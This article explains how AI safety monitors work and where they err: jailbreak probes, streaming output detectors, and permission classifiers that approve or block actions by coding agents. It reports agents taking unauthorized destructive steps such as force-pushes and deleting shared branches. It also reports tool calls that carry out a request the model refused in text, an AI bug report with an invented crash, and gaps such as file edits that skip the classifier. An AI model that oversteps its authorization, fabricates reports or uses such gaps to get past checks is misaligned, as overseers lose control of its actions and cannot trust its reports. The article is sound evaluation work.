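The researchers also changed the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss would train the probe to score that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push its score towards a useless 50%.

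The new loss weights each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score at that position, so positions the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, provided its score rises once the harm begins.

In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. If 99 of 100 positions score −3 and one scores +3, that one position receives about 80% of the weight. The total loss is about 2.5, compared with about 0.08 for a plain average over the positions. The large penalty suits a detector that runs during writing, because a single flag cuts off everything after it. The probe stopped the most attacks when the researchers used both the averaging and the weighting.

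The researchers then compared the probe with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe stopped almost as many attacks as the classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Two guardrails with the same refusal rate on general conversation can therefore differ noticeably in how often they refuse harmless requests from chemists.

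Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so a probe adds more new information than another classifier would. Predicting the effect on false positives would require the same comparison for harmless requests, which the researchers did not report.

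In the final system, a probe score above a threshold sends the exchange to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. A low classifier score can offset a mildly high probe score, but not a sufficiently high one. The rule is therefore less strict than one that requires both detectors to flag.

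### What the 0.05% refusal rate means

Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a guardrail records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Blocking every exchange the probe escalated would have caused about 110 times as many blocks as blocking only those the complete system flagged.

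*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. It reports each system's compute use relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and counts an attack method as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
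| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less compute than the others and resisted attack best, although its figure for attack resistance is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

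Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version of the original, at 0.073%, the drop is only about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The cascade of two language models, for example, would refuse about 360 exchanges per million, compared with about 500 for the final system. The systems protected different Claude models, so differences in traffic may account for some of the gap. Still, the table gives no evidence that adding the probe reduced refusals, and the probe's clearest benefit is the lower cost.

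None of these figures measures precision. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. With 50 flags in 100,000 exchanges, precision could be 10% or 90%. The low flag rate shows only that false positives were very rare on this traffic under these rules.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

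A detector that can stop a reply partway has to judge unfinished text. In the security lesson, the unsafe code comes first, followed by the warning and the corrected version. When a check runs right after the code, nothing in the text yet shows that the code is a bad example. If the detector stops the reply there, the teacher gets the bad example without the correction. But if the detector waits for a warning and none comes, the reader has already received the harmful part.

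*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that common tools use detectors trained on complete replies to check partial ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on false positives. Their streaming false-positive rate is the share of safe replies that a detector flags at any point while the text is being written.

On the researchers' own test set, which includes models' written reasoning and their answers, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 95.3 on complete replies. When it checked replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe ones at some point. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8 on complete replies and flagged 59.4% of the safe ones when run sentence by sentence. The gap was smaller on other test sets, but a good score on finished text doesn't guarantee few false alarms while text is being written.

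Part of the reason is that a reply of 16 sentences gets 16 checks, and any of them can stop it. If each check had a 1% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, the checks would stop about 15% of safe replies of that length. The real figure should be lower because each check covers nearly the same text as the one before, so their errors are correlated. The risk still grows with length.

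In an extreme case, a probe that Kramár and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.1% of short harmless coding prompts and 82% of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It based its score on the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt. The probe they chose for further work averages scores over ten-token windows and then takes the highest average. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

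Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which is designed for unfinished text, scores each token but flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its average F1 score as about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete text. In 813 replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the detector's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases.

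Running the complete-text version repeatedly would take a lot of compute. If it rereads everything after every 32 new tokens, it reads about 40,800 tokens over 50 checks for a 1,600-token reply, unless the system can reuse earlier work.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a detector, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead of finding the point where it starts. They generate many possible continuations of a partial reply and teach the detector to predict their average harmfulness. StreamGuard's F1 on streamed replies was 81.9, against 80.4 for the streaming Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Forecasting can allow earlier intervention, but it may also penalize a harmless opening that often leads to harmful text. Alibaba's team ran into this problem when it used generated continuations to label its training data, and added a second model to confirm that the text so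 far was already unsafe. The small improvement in F1 does not show whether StreamGuard flags more safe replies.

### Holding text back or checking as it appears

A system can also delay the text slightly. SentGuard, the detector that Yu and colleagues built, works with a buffer that holds each sentence back from the reader until it passes. The model writes the next sentence while SentGuard checks the current one. This lets the detector evaluate a complete thought instead of a fragment.

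The researchers simulated the delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds, for the last piece, because the model usually takes longer to write a piece than SentGuard takes to check it. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes pieces faster than SentGuard can check them, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. A single check at the end also adds 36 milliseconds, but then the system must either hide the whole reply until it is complete or show it unchecked.

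The buffer helps more with late flags than with early ones. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies at some point. The test sets focus on sensitive subjects, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. A one-sentence delay would not keep the security lesson from being flagged if the warning came three sentences after the code.

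PGuard works closer to the level of single tokens. It takes activations from three layers of the protected model and learns how much weight to give each layer at each position. It calculates a probability for each of 29 risk categories and flags the text if any probability reaches its category's threshold. An operator can therefore be strict about weapons and lenient about financial advice, and can choose whether a flag triggers a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the reply.

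The simplest version of PGuard judges each position separately. Two others also use information from earlier tokens, one through running averages and the other through a small network that updates a memory at every token. Lin and colleagues found that flags from the running-average version were steadier. In about 93% of the samples it flagged, the risk score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60–69% for the versions without memory. The versions with memory also wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies in tests of excessive refusal.

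To save computation, PGuard can update its memory at every token but calculate a score only at every tenth, so a risk may be scored up to nine tokens late. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the versions tested slowed text generation by 0.8% to 2.3%.

Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. Lin and colleagues calculated this from scores at every token, so scoring only every tenth token would flag replies slightly later. The figure excludes unsafe replies that PGuard missed and does not measure how often early flags were wrong.

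PGuard sends its scores alongside the text and lets the application decide when to display it. If the application shows each token immediately, a few words can reach the reader before the next score. Holding back ten tokens would prevent this. The wait would be shorter than SentGuard's for most sentences, but the detector's decision would sometimes come mid-sentence.

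## Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent's command is complete before it runs, so the system can hold it until the check finishes. In that respect, a command is easier to check than text that a model is still writing. But it is harder to judge, because the judgment depends on facts that the command doesn't contain.

Before an agent's action runs, a guardrail has to check whether the user authorized it and whether anyone could undo it. For example, a force-push overwrites the shared history of a software project with the agent's own version. A guardrail should allow a force-push if the user asked for one, but if the user only said "clean up this pull request", the same command could destroy a colleague's work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls agents "overeager" when they take steps the user never authorized while doing a harmless task. It treats this as a problem of authorization,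 since the agent may still complete the task well.

A check on the agent's text won't reliably catch such steps. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found cases in all six where the model refused a harmful request in its text while its tool calls carried the request out. A guardrail that read only the reply would miss these cases. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that how often a model refuses in chat is a poor guide to how safely it uses tools.

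### Approval fatigue

The obvious way to check authorization is to ask the user. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started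 in a mode that bypasses all prompts.

Removing approval prompts without replacing them is risky. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious material in the working environments of six coding agents. Attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time when automatic approval was off and 95.6% when it was on.

People who do read the prompts may not learn much from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking prompt to run a project's setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

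Researchers call the loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and shows how a guardrail that requires approval for hundreds of routine actions can produce worse oversight than one that requires it for five. This result comes from a model, without human subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

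### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides most approvals. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Each action goes through up to three tiers.

The first tier lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, and actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but suspends broad ones, such as one that allows any Python command, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

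The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that the user can review these edits through version control.

The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. For example, the billing assistant from earlier can read a log and edit the billing script without being checked, but the classifier checks any attempt to restart the job or delete a database table.

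The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could claim that the user had "implicitly approved" an action, and that claim might lead the classifier to allow it. Anthropic also withholds the tools' output, since a web page or file can contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

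If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. But Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

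Anthropic now also gives the classifier the project's standing instructions to Claude. When a command could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any before the command runs and passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier's instructions list block rules (more than twenty in the March version) against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A list of exceptions permits harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing packages the project already declares. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for.

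Auto mode is deliberately strict about that last step. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies and the deletion could not be undone.

Some false positives occur because the classifier lacks information about a company. By default, it treats only the current project as trusted, so it treats the company's own storage as an outside destination until someone adds it to the settings. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this kind of information.

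Whether a block counts as a false positive can depend on the rules in force. In March, Anthropic gave pushing directly to a project's main branch as an example of an action to block. The current rules generally allow it, so the same block could count as correct in March and as a false positive now.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only when both stages flag it. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first one's computation.

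### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would cut the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

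The 17% miss rate is quite uncertain. The classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Sampling error matters much less for the 0.4%, but it's unclear what that figure measures. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided that the employees' tool calls were harmless. If it assumed that all of them were, the 0.4% is the share of calls flagged, and the false-positive rate could be lower. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If half the calls were of these kinds, the rate among the actions the classifier judged would be 0.8%. Outside companies may also see more false positives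 than Anthropic's employees, whose settings probably list the company's own systems.

Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a long task. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance that at least one call is wrongly blocked. Anthropic considers this tolerable because a blocked agent can usually find another way to continue.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, or took one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

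According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough, and an approval normally covers only one action. If applied consistently, this standard would prevent misses like the ones above, but it would also block actions that some users reasonably thought they had already approved.

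### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but has no network access. Nothing reviews routine actions inside the sandbox, but when Codex asks to go beyond it, a second agent called Auto-review decides whether to allow the action.

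OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation shows that this reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It gets relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where job abc123 came from, but hostile text in a tool output can also reach it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that their own adversarial testing found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

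In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, described as illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times.

The same seven denials give two approval rates. Auto-review approved 99.0% of the actions it reviewed, while 99.93% of all actions went ahead. The second figure mostly reflects the sandbox, where 92.8% of actions ran without review and would have gone ahead even if Auto-review had denied everything it saw.

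OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because ordinary internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack. Including deletion and data tampering lowered that rate to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

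Comparing OpenAI's 90.3% with the 83% of real overeager actions that Anthropic's classifier caught tells us little about which system is better. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, and the two companies may define overeagerness differently. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its figure.

### Why an approval rate is not a false-positive rate

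An approval rate is 100% minus the flag rate, so it doesn't show how many denials were mistakes either. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot could all be correct or all be wrong, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1% of the reviewed actions.

OpenAI's usability test comes closer to measuring false positives. In a sample of user-approved actions from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If users had been right to approve all the sampled actions, Auto-review's false-positive rate on them would be 0.9%.

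Users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. Suppose they approved 1,000 actions, 20 of which were harmful. A reviewer that denied only those 20 would score 98%, because the test would count its correct denials as false positives, while a reviewer that approved all 1,000 would get a perfect score. The measured 0.9% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate for actions users approved, and the test can't reveal harmful actions that both the user and Auto-review approved. A detector trained on these labels would learn to approve the kinds of harmful actions that users approve out of fatigue.

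Past permission decisions may be unreliable labels for a system that learns from them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or haste.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve each action let through about 40% of those seven.

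Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules could have provided more considered labels, but participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. About 60% of the excessive actions in this group went through, nearly all of them after a participant approved the prompt.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic gave the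 same commands to the classifier.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to reconstruct how the verdicts overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more commands.

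Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but even near the start they approved roughly five out of six, so something besides fatigue from the session must explain most of the failures. Testers may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, or may not have understood the commands. They also had little to lose because none of the code was theirs. Developers working on their own projects might do better.

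People did much better in Yan's study, refusing about 60% of the excessive actions. They had more reason to be suspicious, because seven of the 18 actions were excessive and they had practiced on examples first. Automated review in that study did no better than people, letting through roughly 46% of the excessive actions. The study didn't use Anthropic's classifier, and its tasks were everyday ones such as email and purchases. The advantage of automated review evidently depends on the reviewer, the people and the task.

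The tester study is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers far more often than inattentive testers do, but it provides no estimate of precision because it did not measure false positives. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many ordinary commands the testers refused or how many the classifier would have blocked.

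Anthropic's other August evidence has the same gap. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a denial since mid-May, and presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But this is only a per-session flag rate, which doesn't measure how many denials were correct.

Anthropic also examined real sessions, but only those that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

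### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their own products, and Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British safety company, supplied synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate for the strengthened version.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to redirect agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he wanted more independent confirmation.

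The most detailed independent test is less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests, such as canceling old jobs or deleting old branches. Each request involved both things the user had authorized the agent to change and similar things it was supposed to leave alone, with a fixed rule determining which were which.

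The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%), so 22 of its 49 blocks were wrong.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. For example, auto mode might block a command to cancel a colleague's job but allow the agent to remove the same job by editing the file that lists it. The agent often edited files because the usual command was missing from the test environment, and wasn't trying to evade the check. Under the current rules, most project edits still skip the classifier.

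The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. Across all actions, auto mode wrongly blocked 9.2% of safe ones on low-impact systems and 34.8% on high-impact ones, such as live services. Some of those blocks were repeats, because the agent retried blocked restart commands one at a time.

Ji and colleagues chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorized, and such cases are far rarer in ordinary work, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's. They used another Claude model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

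*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in any check that reads only the conversation and the command. Many projects include a "clean" command that deletes temporary files. The same command might remove only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, because a separate file defines what "clean" does.

Their alternative, Caper, saves a snapshot of a sandbox's contents before running each command there. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and whether it tried to use the network. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

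To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Any block on a twin's command is wrong by design, so the twins give a cleaner measure of false positives than past user approvals do. Six existing systems, including auto mode, allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of them and blocked 1.0% of the twins. Systems that read only text tended to block both the dangerous commands and their twins.

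Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this benchmark. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product as sold. Caper can't undo effects outside its sandbox. It cuts off network access during the trial run, so it can record an attempt to send data but can't try out an email, a payment or a change to a live service.

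## Deciding which findings and factual claims to show

Some tools only produce a report, such as a list of suspected bugs or an answer containing factual claims, and the guardrail withholds the items that are probably wrong. Raising precision, the share of displayed items that are correct, can also hide real bugs. The developer therefore has to decide how likely an item must be to be correct before the tool shows it.

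### When a finding is worth showing

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes an automatic reviewer that reads a proposed code change and comments on likely bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for choosing its comments:

expected value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time it takes to check, and F is the further harm of a false alarm, such as lost trust. V counts in full because the developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right. The value is above zero, and the comment worth showing, when

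p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The minimum probability is then 15/70, or about 21%. The table varies these invented numbers.

| Finding | Saved (min) | Checking (min) | False alarm (min) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Typo in a code comment | 3 | 5 | 10 | Never worth showing |
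| Ordinary bug, where false alarms do more harm | 60 | 5 | 215 | 80% |
| Serious flaw that is slow to check | 600 | 240 | 10 | 41% |

The typo isn't worth reporting even if the tool is certain of it, because checking the report takes more time than the correction saves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that correct comments about style can have negative value.

The precision of the displayed list can be well above the 21% minimum for each finding. If a tool has four findings with probabilities of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the rule shows the first three, and their expected precision is 60%. Still, 21% may seem low for OpenAI, which puts precision ahead of recall here because developers bypass a noisy reviewer. That would make F much larger than ten minutes. F is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it probably isn't constant, since the tenth false alarm in a week does more damage than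 the first.

A mistake in deciding whether to show a finding mostly affects the reader's own time, whereas a mistake in deciding whether to block harmful output can hurt other people. The decision still requires a realistic estimate of p, the probability that the finding is correct, because a tool that assigns a probability of 95% to every finding will show them all.

### How often developers act on a comment

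Many earlier code review tools received little more than the changed lines. With only those lines, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. OpenAI found that it caught more important bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code, and that training it specifically for review helped further. Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most certain problems, or as many as possible.

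In use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI also found that authors acted on 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex. These figures date from 2025, so they describe older models.

The share of comments that led to changes, 52.7%, is only a rough guide to precision. An author may accept a wrong comment because the suggested edit looks harmless, especially if Codex can make it, or ignore a correct comment because the bug is minor. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 10% of the 527 that led to changes were wrong and 30% of the 473 ignored ones were correct. Precision would then be about 62%. If authors accepted more wrong comments and ignored fewer correct ones, it could easily be below 50%.

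The gap between 53% and 46% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less precise on AI-written code, or people may be quicker to abandon an AI-written change than to repair it. OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't react.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on a set of bugs that developers had already confirmed. Giving it more computing time mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. But testing on known bugs can't show whether a new finding is right, so someone still has to investigate it.

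### Confirming a bug by running the code

The tool can do part of that investigation itself. To check a possible crash on certain files, it can create such a file, run the program on it in an isolated environment, and report the bug only if the program fails as predicted. To check a possible calculation error, it can write a test with the expected result and see whether the code fails. This works only if that result is right.

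Memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are especially easy to confirm. A tool called an address sanitizer adds checks to the program and reports a faulty access when it happens. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's security researchers concentrated on these errors because the results from a crash monitor or sanitizer are hard to dispute.

The guardrail has to run the code itself, because a model can invent a convincing report. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report sent to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl. The crash and debugging session in the report were made up, and the function named as the cause didn't exist.

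Reproducing a bug is strong evidence that it exists, but failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the bug might appear only under heavy load or the tool might have set up the program incorrectly. The scanner described earlier produced 100 findings, 40 of them real. If it reproduces 30 of the real bugs and wrongly confirms one spurious finding, showing only reproduced findings raises precision from 40% to 97% but hides ten real bugs. A developer might put the unreproduced findings in a separate list marked as unconfirmed.

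Microsoft's bug-finding system, MDASH, combines several such filters. According to InfoQ (2026), separate AI agents look for flaws, debate them, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit what remains. Microsoft reports that the system found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many of its new findings are right.

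### Why real applications give no false-positive rate

Some bugs are harder to confirm because the fault depends on what the application is for. For example, a web page that shows an invoice to any logged-in user is faulty only if invoices are meant to be private. This kind of bug is called broken access control. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding it by reading the source code without running it.

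ABSENTIA first lists an application's routes, which are the addresses and actions the application accepts requests for. Then, one route at a time, a language model works out what rules the route should enforce, such as "only the account that owns an invoice may read it", and tries to describe a request that would break one. To report a finding, the model must name the rule, the relevant code, the request and the resulting harm.

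The researchers tested the tool on 30 known vulnerabilities in real applications. A second, stronger model judged whether the reports in a sample were correct.

| Method | Known vulnerabilities found | Average reports per case | Reports the second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searching freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One route at a time, with a rule-breaking request | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

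The agent searching freely had the highest precision but missed 27 of the 30 vulnerabilities. Requiring a rule-breaking request cut the number of reports by about a third without losing known bugs, but its effect on precision is less clear. A security researcher on the team rechecked 73 reports without seeing the model's verdicts, and confirmed 42% of those produced with the requirement and 43% of those produced without it.

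These tests can't provide a false-positive rate, the share of safe code that ABSENTIA wrongly reports. Calculating it requires a list of safe code, and nobody has one for a real application, because code with no known vulnerability may contain an undiscovered one.

However, Duarte and colleagues could run ABSENTIA on each application after its maintainers had fixed the known bug, when any report of that bug had to be a false alarm. ABSENTIA stopped reporting 17 of the 19 bugs it had found and kept reporting the other two. This check is useful, but it covers only one bug in each application.

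The researchers measured the false-positive rate on the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial application in which every case is labeled safe or vulnerable. It covers other kinds of bug, mostly ones where a user's input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. On 677 cases written in Python, ABSENTIA wrongly flagged 42% of the safe ones when it ran on MiniMax-2.5, an inexpensive open model, and 14% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. With Claude Sonnet 5 it also caught more of the vulnerable cases, 95% instead of 85%, but the run cost 6.2 times as much. On the Java version, which the researchers ran only with MiniMax-2.5, it wrongly flagged 62% of the safe cases.

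The Python rates are averages over ten categories of bug. If they applied evenly to all the Python cases, the stronger model would raise precision from about 53% to 79%. But more than a third of those cases are vulnerable, and if only one in 100 were vulnerable, the stronger model's precision would be about 6%.

ABSENTIA also gives its highest confidence rating to most of its findings, so OpenAI's rule would do little to sort them. A reviewer has to read roughly two reports for each one that proves correct.

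### How many AI-reported vulnerabilities hold up

By November 2, 2026, Claude models had reported 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's running totals (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real.

The firms reproduce each issue, so the 94.2% is good evidence that most of the reviewed bugs exist. It may not apply to the other 83% of the candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones. It also doesn't mean that maintainers agreed with the reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

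A guardrail's precision also depends on whether its findings only have to be real bugs or have to be serious ones too. Anthropic reports that in an earlier count, outside reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

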